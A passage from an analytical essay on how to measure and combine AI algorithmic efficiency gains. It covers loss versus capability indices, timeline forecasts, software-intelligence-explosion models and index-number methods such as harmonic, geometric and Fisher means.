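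The companies have not published the compute for these models, and it was probably not equal. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as o3, the gain would be 5x to 7x measured by loss and 200x measured by capability. Assuming a different compute ratio would change both estimates by the same factor, so they would still differ by a factor of about 27 to 40.

The capability column is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 imply different effects of compute, and using one or the other would change the 230x to 100x or 2,000x. Anthropic's version of the index may also have a slightly different scale from Epoch AI's. Part of the 230x is not a saving, because o3 needed extra compute for reinforcement learning and uses more compute to answer each question. But even with a tenfold error, the two columns would disagree, with o3 more than 20 times ahead of GPT-4o by capability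 and level with it by loss.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would behave under a limit on loss. A company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, because customers do not pay for pretraining loss. It could also train a small base model cheaply and rely on very heavy reinforcement learning, or move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage. In both cases, an efficiency gain calculated from loss would be too low, even though the finished model need not be any worse.

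### Why capability scores show no break in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index shows a break at that point. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indices let models use as many tokens as are helpful, so improvement in either raises their scores.

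Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2025 better pretraining adds 2 points to OpenAI's scores and better use of tokens adds 12. In 2026, pretraining adds 12 and token use adds 2. The index rises by 14 points in both years, but loss barely changes in 2025 and drops sharply in 2026.

The METR researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than METR's reports. It fits the record before 2026 well, when OpenAI's scores rose quickly while its loss barely fell. It fits 2026 only if gains from using more tokens slowed just as pretraining progress sped up, and by enough to hide the change. That would be a coincidence unless the two are connected, for instance because OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from one to the other. METR also notes that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less marked, partly because Anthropic's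 loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Capability trends differ between the companies too. nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued since then, that the index's speed-up in 2024 reflected a change at OpenAI, whose models then led the index. Anthropic's trend did not change in 2024, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up both companies' progress in the same way, about a year apart. If so, a trend drawn through whichever company is ahead could appear to show two successive accelerations in AI, even though each company accelerated only once.

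### Gains after pretraining depend on the task

Researchers were measuring gains from post-training well before reasoning models existed. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods such as better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. They found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the benchmark their inventors had used, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use such a method typically cost less than 1 percent as much as its original training. The gains were often narrow, as with InstructGPT.

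The three Claude Sonnets provide a newer and in some ways better measurement. Because their losses are equal, nearly all of the 10.5-point improvement over eight months probably came after pretraining, whereas comparisons between most other models mix the two stages. However, the result is an average over many benchmarks and a poor guide to any one of them. The gain was probably larger in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, than in tasks that are hard to grade.

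The WeirdML results fit this, since Epoch AI found no speed-up there when reasoning models arrived. A 14x efficiency gain on the general index could therefore greatly overstate the gain on WeirdML and understate the gain in competition mathematics.

Post-training also takes much more compute than it used to. When it took 1 percent of the compute in a training run, one could leave it out of C and attribute the whole improvement to A. The compute that companies now use for reinforcement learning belongs in C, and leaving it out makes the efficiency gain look larger than it is.

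### How a laboratory might calculate a yearly gain

Rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains inside AI companies circulate without any account of the method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at one, using invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it works out that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model:

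10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

This calculation includes the benefit of the new methods working well at three times the old scale. Davidson wants to know how fast algorithms would improve if companies could not add compute. To measure this, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods using only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain is 2.5x.

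Davidson considers the difference small because companies probably measure progress every year or every few months, and compute grows only a few-fold in that time. Measuring over a longer period can give a very different result. In another of Davidson's examples, a mixture-of-experts design gives a 1.1x gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4x gain at 10^25 FLOP. A company that adopted the design early but measured its value only after scaling up would attribute the full 4x gain to it.

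Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed for both calculations, but they would also have to publish the performance measure they used. A company that compared Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet by loss would report almost no gain from its new methods at either scale, while one that used the capability index could report a gain of more than tenfold.

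## Forecasts that apply one domain's rate to AI in general

Forecasting AI in general requires an efficiency rate for systems that nobody has built yet. Forecasters have usually started from a rate measured in one domain and adjusted it by judgement. The adjustment matters a great deal because the rate compounds. Over a decade, efficiency grows about 14-fold if it improves by 30 percent a year and about 59,000-fold if it improves by 200 percent. Two influential forecasts assumed roughly the lower rate, but later data suggested the higher one.

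### Why Cotra slowed the measured rate

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated when someone would train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the compute required from comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, then worked out when effective compute would reach that level. Her median date was 2053.

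Cotra based her efficiency rate mainly on OpenAI's 16-month doubling time on ImageNet, or about 68 percent a year. She also considered Grace's study of six domains, which a colleague summarised for her as halving times of 13 to 36 months. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her reasons for choosing a slower rate than these. She argued that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so many researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody can do that for transformative AI until it exists, so progress has to come through proxies, such as when a design that helps image classifiers also helps more generally.

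Cotra also thought that transformative AI might require progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. In that case, efficiency gains in vision and language alone would reduce only part of the compute transformative AI needs.

She settled on about 30 percent a year, a doubling time of two to three years. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model, and that some readers would want to adjust the rate in the opposite direction.

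Davidson used about the same rate in a 2023 model that added the effect of AI systems speeding up research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), this model and Epoch AI's later GATE took their compute requirements from Cotra's method. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a best guess that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. One multiplier therefore has to cover every kind of cognitive work. Efficiency gains alone would take about 35 years to close this 10,000-fold gap at 30 percent a year, and about eight years at 200 percent. The model gives shorter times because compute also grows and AI speeds up research.

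Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with later figures from Epoch AI. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Most of the difference came from efficiency, which improved by 200 percent a year. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, which moved the model's estimate for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment from 68 to 30 percent explains only about a third of this error, which is the gap between 30 and 200 percent. The rest was already in the ImageNet figure. Astral Codex Ten attributes it to the easy accuracy target that OpenAI used, but Erdil and Besiroglu found similar rates near that target and at a considerably harder one, so the target can't be the whole explanation.

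Ho and colleagues likewise found a gain of about 200 percent a year for text prediction. This comparison is good evidence that ImageNet was a poor guide to language models, which went on to lead the field. It is much weaker evidence against Cotra's reasons for caution, because nobody has measured an efficiency rate for transformative tasks.

### Epoch AI's domain transfer multiplier

Astral Codex Ten also cites Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the efficiency rate and other important inputs. Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model used probability distributions. It started with the vision rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5x) a year and adjusted it for transformative AI with the domain transfer multiplier.

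The multiplier has a median of about 0.66, and 80 percent of its weight lies between about 0.36 and 1.24. At the median, the yearly gain is

10^(0.4 × 0.66) ≈ 1.8

| Multiplier | Yearly gain | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.355 (10th percentile) | 1.4x | 26x |
| 0.664 (median) | 1.8x | 450x |
| 1 (same as vision) | 2.5x | 10,000x |
| 1.240 (90th percentile) | 3.1x | 91,000x |

The ten-year figures leave out a limit that Epoch AI placed on total improvement, with a median of about five orders of magnitude.

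The distribution came from an internal poll at Epoch AI, so it reflects researchers' beliefs rather than measurements of how well methods transferred. It gives about a 20 percent chance that progress towards transformative AI is faster than progress in vision. Ho and colleagues' revised doubling time of 7.5 months for language corresponds to a multiplier of 1.2, near the top of the range. The sixfold yearly gain estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to 1.9, and the poll gives less than a 2 percent chance of a multiplier that high. The index estimate is very uncertain, but the respondents may well have been too pessimistic about language models.

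The technical appendix uses a higher base rate, 0.55 orders of magnitude a year. This rate is probably left over from an earlier version, since its spread matches the range of 0.35 to 0.75 from a poll that Epoch AI had since replaced with the vision estimate. The higher rate raises the median gain from 1.8x to 2.3x a year, which compounds to a tenfold difference over ten years.

Stating the multiplier separately is still better than building the adjustment into the rate, because a reader who thinks vision methods transfer well can set the multiplier to 1 and see how the forecast changes.

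### Research that speeds itself up

Cotra and Epoch AI treated the efficiency rate as something AI itself does not affect, but the rate could also rise because AI systems do the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all AI software research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software further. If each improvement came faster than the last, the result would be what they call a software intelligence explosion.

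Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. *Estimating Idea Production* describes the balance with an equation from growth economics:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. A larger β means that improvements become harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra effort helps more. If A and I both grow at steady rates, the left side is constant, so A^β and I^λ must grow equally fast. This gives

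r = λ / β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

If efficiency doubles every nine months and research input every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

In the automated case, doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. Each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. In Eth and Davidson's example, the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days, and efficiency still improves about 30-fold in the first year. With r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days.

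### Estimates of r from other domains

Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software.

| Domain | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, counted in practice data | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Image classification | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.1 |
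| Chess engines | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

The language figure comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which also gives 1.3 for image classification. The other figures come from *Estimating Idea Production*.

One could reasonably apply r across domains even if efficiency rates do not transfer, because r adjusts for research input, and a field can improve slowly simply because few people work on it. If very different kinds of software all had an r near 1.5, we might expect a similar value for AI research in general. But the central estimates run from 0.8 to 3.5. At 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before, and at 3.5 it takes 39 percent less time. Four of the six ranges include values on both sides of 1, so even within those domains it is unclear whether successive doublings would get slower or faster.

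Research input is also hard to define. For chess, one could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone working on game-playing programs. *Estimating Idea Production* notes that the narrower count often grows much faster when a field is new, which makes r look smaller. The vision estimate counts authors who published on both computer vision and deep learning. It leaves out ideas from other fields and the growing compute available for experiments. Vision researchers could borrow the Transformer from language research, but a system that has to improve AI as a whole cannot rely on another field for part of the work. More seriously, the survey warns that in many cases no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect.

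Eth and Davidson consider chess, linear programming, logic solvers and reinforcement learning less relevant to leading AI systems than vision. The chess engines and solvers in the data mostly do not use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures practice data instead of compute. Even the vision figure measures training compute, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run them. OpenAI found similar rates for the two in image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running models.

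Eth and Davidson start mainly from vision data. They raise their estimate of r by up to a factor of 2 for improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps by another factor of 2 for new capabilities, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware for experiments and automated researchers would not. The final range depends more on these judgements than on the vision data. Cotra and Epoch AI, by contrast, mostly adjusted the measured rate downwards.

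Broader forecasts already use these estimates. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. According to Tadepalli, their central value of r is 1.2 and is based on computer vision.

Growth may also be less dramatic than the equation implies when r is above 1, because new models take time to train. Eth and Davidson note that if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If the runs stop getting shorter, progress can still be fast, but it cannot keep accelerating in this way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the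 time for one trip around the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but does not approach infinity at any fixed date.

### Davidson's reply to the scale objection

Past estimates of r come from years when training compute grew quickly. If many improvements work better in larger training runs, some of the measured gain came from the extra compute and would not occur with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small. He illustrates it with a hypothetical year in which the gain was 3.3x at the new amount of compute and 2.5x at the old.

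Since r depends on growth rates, these gains have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 ≈ 0.77

The correction lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 1.4, the central estimate for vision, would fall to about 1.1, and Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. The second drop would take r below 1, changing the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

Davidson's reply also assumes that the methods being compared are at most a year apart. Companies probably make such comparisons, but most published estimates compare methods over a decade or more. Forethought calculates that holding compute at 10^18 FLOP lengthens the efficiency doubling time for language models from about 7 months to about 13. Applying the same correction to Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.9 would reduce it to about 1.

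Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely, because each increase in compute may make a new set of improvements worth finding. If developers first scaled up training runs from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP, automated researchers might find many improvements that are useless today. Estimates based on past progress at a fixed scale could then be too low. The argument is speculative, but it is a good reason not to treat the corrected r as a constant either.

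### Tadepalli's two conditions

Using a single r means treating any increase in software quality as more research labour. Tadepalli objects that this makes enough copies of a weak researcher equivalent to a brilliant one. His model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. This efficiency is in running models, whereas the efficiency gain in effective compute is in training them.

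Research needs many different tasks, and work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. If L is the number of human researchers, X the automated labour measured in researchers and α the share of tasks that AI can do, total research output cannot exceed either of these limits:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L + X

σ measures how well tasks substitute for one another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers. If AI can do half of the tasks, output cannot exceed that of about 5,900 researchers, however cheaply the AI runs, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do nearly all the tasks but there are only enough chips to do the work of 1,000 researchers, output cannot exceed that of 2,000 researchers. Making the AI more capable then spreads the same automated labour over more tasks.

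An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r. Tadepalli's central estimates of r are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In a simulation that drew the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, both values exceeded 1 in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover noisy, mostly historical data. The finding that efficiency has the lower r is more robust, and held in 80 percent of draws.

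The efficiency rate is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

That rate is a weighted average across domains. Half the weight goes to the fall in the cost of running language models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally between three estimates of training efficiency. Dividing each rate by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff (0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale) gives the efficiency return that rate would imply by itself.

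| Efficiency measure | Rate per year, logarithmic | Weight | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training language models, scale-independent gains only | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | | 1.07 |

Giving all four measures equal weight would lower the average rate to 0.79 and the return to 0.92, which is below the threshold. Tadepalli has a good reason to favour the first measure, since the compute needed to run models determines how many automated researchers the chips can support. But that measure is based on a small set of open models over a short period.

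The lowest figure is probably too low for this purpose. It leaves out the whole gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, much of which remains at fixed compute. Forethought's 13-month doubling time corresponds to a rate of about 0.64. Using this in place of 0.09 would raise the equally weighted return to about 1.1. But that rate comes almost entirely from one change of architecture, so it may be hard to repeat.

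The capability estimate also depends on domain. It uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks are much closer to AI research than labelling photographs or playing chess, but unlike much real research, they have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could limit progress however many automated researchers there are.

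### Would better AI research make AI better at everything else?

AI could improve rapidly at AI research without improving as quickly at law, medicine or controlling robots. Neither of Tadepalli's conditions requires any progress outside AI research. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses whether an intelligence explosion could stop because AI excels in the laboratory but not in the real world. Davidson thinks it would not.

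The best reason to expect wider gains is that AI research produces methods for training AI. Eth and Davidson point out that developers can use a gain in training efficiency to train more powerful models, which tend to do better at many tasks. Automated researchers could also work directly on other domains, as human researchers do, by designing better training tasks or finding ways to learn from less data. If efficiency improved 1,000-fold for AI research and only a third of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, carried over to another domain, efficiency there would still improve tenfold.

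An automated research loop would improve fastest where a computer can check the results quickly. Programming and many machine-learning experiments meet that condition, but judging a legal strategy or a new treatment can take months or years. Many domains also need data that a data centre cannot produce alone, such as records of how a robot's movements worked in a real kitchen. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better text contributed more than better training recipes to recent gains in small language models, so better methods alone may bring much less progress where good data are scarce. Cotra's concern about narrow benchmarks also applies, since a system could become extremely good at the measured parts of AI research without improving much at anything else.

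Efficiency gains seem more likely to carry over to other domains when they come from methods that help models learn from any kind of data than when they come from training on research tasks. It is hard to say which source would dominate. Forethought thinks that generalising to tasks unlike those in training is probably the main benefit of reinforcement learning, but it knows of no clear public proposal for measuring how well models do it. Without such a measure, a company could record a large efficiency gain on its own research tasks and not know how much of it applied to work in a hospital or a factory.

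## Ways to combine unequal gains into one number

Combining efficiency gains from across AI into one number is much like measuring inflation. Bread, televisions and jeans change in price by different amounts, and the inflation rate depends on how statisticians average these changes. In AI, the compute needed for a fixed piece of work, such as training a classifier to a given accuracy, takes the place of a price. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1888 that "there are as many kinds of average as there are purposes" (quoted in Diewert 2021, *Consumer Price Index Theory*).

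Suppose that over some period, methods become 25 times as efficient in vision, 60 times in language and 8 times in games, and that a laboratory uses 20, 70 and 10 percent of its training compute on these domains, respectively. These invented figures show how much the common rules for combining gains can differ in their results.

| Rule | Total gain | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 31x | Saving on the old mix of work, if the shares are those of the old budget |
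| Arithmetic mean | 48x | Extra compute the old methods would need for the new mix of work, if the shares are those of the new budget |
| Geometric mean | 41x | Growth in output, if the best split of compute stays the same as methods improve |
| Smallest gain | 8x | Growth in output, if every domain is necessary and compute cannot move between them |
| Product | 12,000x | None |

### The old mix of work and the new one

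If the shares describe an old budget of 100 units, the same work now takes

20/25 + 70/60 + 10/8 ≈ 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.25 ≈ 3.2 units

The saving is 100/3.2, or about 31x, which is the harmonic mean of the gains. Games used a tenth of the old budget but take up 39 percent of the new one, because they improved least. They also limit further savings. If language training needed no compute, the total saving would rise only to 49x, and if vision needed none either, it would stop at 80x. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, connects the harmonic mean with Amdahl's law, a rule in computer design that speeding up one part of a job cannot reduce the time the other parts take.

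If the shares describe a new budget of 100 units, the old methods would need

20 × 25 + 70 × 60 + 10 × 8 = 4,780 units

to do the same work. That is 48 times as much, the arithmetic mean of the gains. It is higher than 31x because this laboratory does a different mix of work, with much more language in it. For a laboratory that kept its old mix, the shares would change from 20, 70 and 10 percent to about 25, 36 and 39 percent, and the arithmetic mean with those new shares would also be 31x.

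Economists have names for both calculations. A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket of goods at old and new prices, and a Paasche index does the same for the new basket. The harmonic mean above is one divided by the Laspeyres index of compute costs, and the arithmetic mean is one divided by the Paasche index. Diewert calls the two indexes equally plausible and argues that, if an agency needs one number, it should take their geometric mean, known as the Fisher index. If our laboratory divided its compute 20, 70 and 10 in both periods, the Fisher gain would be

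√(31.1 × 47.8) ≈ 39

Another compromise, the Törnqvist index, weights the logarithm of each good's price change by that good's average share of spending in the two periods. Here it gives 41x, the same as the weighted geometric mean.

The choice of formula makes little difference for ordinary prices. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Price index theory* (2022) gives an example with bread, apples, beer, televisions and jeans, in which no price moves by more than about 18 percent. The Laspeyres index is 98.5, the Paasche 97.6, the Fisher 98.1 and the Törnqvist 98.0. In the compute example, the highest of the four combined gains is more than 50 percent above the lowest, because the individual gains range from 8x to 60x.

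These formulas also assume that the same tasks can be done in both periods. If the new budget includes a task that the old methods could not do, the gain on that task is infinite, and so is the arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean stays finite because the old budget did not include the task, but it leaves out what may be the most important improvement.

### The dispute over the geometric mean

Computer designers had a similar argument in the 1980s about how to average a machine's speed over several test programs. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for results expressed as ratios to a reference machine. Its advantage is that the choice of reference machine does not affect the comparison.

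A simple average of efficiency gains can depend on which method is the reference. Suppose that method X needs half as much compute as method Y in vision but twice as much in language. The simple average of X's gains over Y is (2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.25, and the average of Y's gains over X is the same. Each method therefore appears 25 percent more efficient than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, which indicates no overall difference.

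Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because a computer should be judged by the total time it takes to do its work. Smith used an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper that gives the first of two programs a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4.

| | Processor X | Processor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first program | 20 | 10 |
| Time on second program | 40 | 80 |
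| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 |

Processor Y takes more than a third longer to do the work, but the geometric mean makes it look faster. Smith advised adding up the times before comparing machines. For AI, that means adding up a method's FLOP across domains before dividing by the reference method's total.

This is good advice for a laboratory that knows what it will train. It is less useful for a researcher whose benchmarks are only a sample of what AI might do, because that researcher has no definite workload to add up. The geometric mean is easier to defend in that case, though it summarizes typical gains and doesn't measure what anyone would actually save.

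The product of the three gains, 12,000x, is inconsistent with the example even as a hypothetical budget. If every method had worked fully in all three domains, researchers would have measured 12,000x in each, instead of 25x, 60x and 8x.

### Domains that supply one another

Averages of this kind treat domains as separate, but a language model can write captions for the photographs that train a vision model. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, studied the same situation in whole economies, where some industries make inputs for others. He showed that

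total productivity growth = sum of (industry's sales / final output) × (industry's productivity growth)

The ratios in the first bracket are called Domar weights, after the economist who proposed them. They can add up to more than 1 because an industry's sales include goods that other industries use as inputs.

Suppose that 10 of the 70 units of language compute are used to produce captions for vision. Vision then uses 30 units of inputs, made up of its own 20 and the 10 for captions. The weights are 0.3 for vision, 0.7 for language and 0.1 for games, which add up to 1.1. A 1 percent improvement in every domain therefore raises output by about 1.1 percent, because vision benefits from both its own better methods and captions that take less compute to produce. Averaging the gains with weights of 20, 70 and 10 percent would miss this effect.

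Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, describes the result as a first-order approximation, accurate for small changes. The choice of average also matters little when gains are small. If the gains were 2.5, 6 and 0.8 percent instead of 25x, 60x and 8x, the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means would all be between 4.7 and 4.8 percent. Gains as large as those in AI change the weights themselves, so a careful calculation would apply Hulten's rule in short steps and update the weights each time. Hulten also assumes competitive markets, but captions that a laboratory makes for its own use have no market price.

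### Substitution and bottlenecks

How much a 60x gain in language is worth also depends on whether better language models can make up for weaker performance elsewhere. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero if people need different things in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and infinite if one can fully replace another. If each domain keeps the compute it had, the overall gain is

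G = (0.2 × 25^ρ + 0.7 × 60^ρ + 0.1 × 8^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With perfect substitution, ρ is 1 and G is the arithmetic mean, 48x. As σ falls towards zero, G approaches the smallest gain, 8x. A robot that has to see, understand instructions and plan its moves might be close to the second case, if progress in games represents progress in planning.

The 8x limit applies only if compute cannot move, for instance because three companies each own one part of it. To produce eight times as much in every domain, vision needs 6.4 of its 20 units, language 9.3 of its 70, and games all 10. About three-quarters of the compute is then idle. A single laboratory would move the idle compute to games and reach 31x, the harmonic mean. If compute can move freely, the formula becomes

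G = (0.2 × 25^(σ−1) + 0.7 × 60^(σ−1) + 0.1 × 8^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Both formulas assume that the old split of compute was the best one for the old methods.

| Elasticity, σ | Gain if compute stays put | Gain if compute can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8x | 31x |
| 0.5 | 31x | 36x |
| 1 | 41x | 41x |
| 2 | 45x | 48x |
| Infinite | 48x | 60x |

The geometric mean is exact when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, because the best split of compute then does not depend on how unequal the gains are. If the domains were perfect substitutes and compute could move between them, the laboratory would put all its compute into language.

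There seems to be no estimate of σ for these domains. Tadepalli's value of 0.61, which describes substitution between research tasks, would give 35x or 38x here. These two numbers are close, so the bottleneck matters much less when substitution is difficult than when it is impossible.

Researchers have also used this family of averages to try to score general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) starts from scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas, including mathematics, memory and vision. The arithmetic means are 27 percent for GPT-4 and 58 percent for GPT-5. Fourati objects that an arithmetic mean lets excellent mathematics offset a complete lack of long-term memory, and instead averages the generalized means over exponents from 1 to −1, which lowers the scores to 7 and 24 percent.

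Zeros are a problem for such measures. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati reports 16 percent because he replaces zeros with a tiny constant, and a constant a million times smaller would give about 4 percent. Efficiency gains do not have this problem, because a domain without progress has a gain of 1. Still, one such domain can greatly lower the combined gain. Suppose that robotics took a tenth of the old budget and made no progress, and that the other domains' shares shrank proportionally. The harmonic mean would fall from 31x to 8x. If robotics instead took a tenth of the new budget, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 48x to 43x.

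### Who would want which weights

Weighting by compute share suits a company planning a data centre, which needs to know how much computing a given workload will take. An investor or economist would care more about economic value and could weight by revenue. If vision brought in 50 percent of revenue, language 45 percent and games 5 percent, the geometric mean would be 35x instead of 41x. With equal weights, it would be 23x.

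Revenue weights need another correction because compute is only part of a product's cost. If compute makes up half the cost of a vision product, a 25x efficiency gain cuts the total cost from 100 to 52, or by a factor of about 1.9. The gain to use in Hulten's formula is therefore 1.9x rather than 25x.

Real data can be just as sensitive to weights. Across 56 AI models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices at a given quality fell about 7x a year when each model counted equally and about 22x when models were weighted by tokens used. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so part of the gap could be noise. When Zhu tracked the same models from month to month, the price index rose by about a fifth to a quarter a year under both weightings. The fall apparently came from cheaper new models, which an index of existing products leaves out.

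Weighting gains by compute or revenue share is of little use to people concerned with a particular risk. Suppose methods for designing pathogens become ten times as efficient, this work takes 2 percent of the old compute budget, and nothing else improves. The compute needed for the same total work falls by less than 2 percent, though the change could matter more to a biosecurity team than anything else in the budget. The team would want that domain's gain reported separately, much as Anthropic's 2024 policy applied its fourfold threshold to domains relevant to risk.

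For a threat that involves several skills, the right rule depends on how many of them an attacker needs. If the attacker needs all of them, the skill that improves least may be the bottleneck, so the relevant gain in the invented figures would be 8x. If any one skill is enough, the largest gain, 60x, deserves the most attention.

Weights also go out of date. A set based on AI in 2012, when the field centred on image classification, would be of little use for a laboratory that now trains mostly language models. Statistical agencies deal with this by updating their baskets and multiplying the changes from one period to the next, a practice called chaining. The Australian Bureau of Statistics advises against chaining more than once a year, because short-term swings can build up into an error. In one of its examples, prices and quantities return to their starting values after three periods, but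 the chained Laspeyres index ends at 101.6 and the chained Paasche at 98.2, when both should be 100.

### When the mean is far from typical

In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US president wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) wrote that the evidence came from a single example, software for solving linear equations and related problems, and set out to check the claim across computer science.

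Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms. Each family is a set of ways to solve one problem, such as sorting a list. They calculated how much the worst-case number of steps had fallen and could estimate yearly rates for 110 families. Just under half had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year.

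The median family improved by 15 percent a year on problems with a million inputs. Sherry and Thompson do not give a mean, but the fastest 14 percent of families would by themselves put it above

0.14 × 1,000 = 140 percent a year

even if all the others had stood still. The mean is therefore more than nine times the median. Someone who applied it to a family chosen at random would usually be far too optimistic.

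As with neural networks, the rate of improvement depends on scale. The median rate was 6 percent a year for problems with a thousand inputs and 28 percent for problems with a billion. In one family of algorithms, which find the closest match to an item in a dataset, the total gain ranged from 15 times at a hundred inputs to about 4 million times at a hundred million.

The results also depend on how one treats gains that nobody can use. Reducing a problem from 2^(2n) steps to 2^n is an enormous improvement when n is a billion, but no computer could finish either calculation. Sherry and Thompson count such improvements as zero. Otherwise, a few of them would determine the mean.

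These are exact algorithms with provable step counts, not neural networks, and each family counts equally regardless of how much people use it. The distribution of gains across AI could be less extreme. But researchers have measured progress mainly in popular domains, so an average of published AI gains may be as unrepresentative as the council's linear solvers.

### A matrix for portability

Since gains multiply, it is convenient to express portability between two domains as a share of the logarithm, m. A gain of A in one domain is then worth A^m in another. A 10x gain with a portability of one half is worth

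10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

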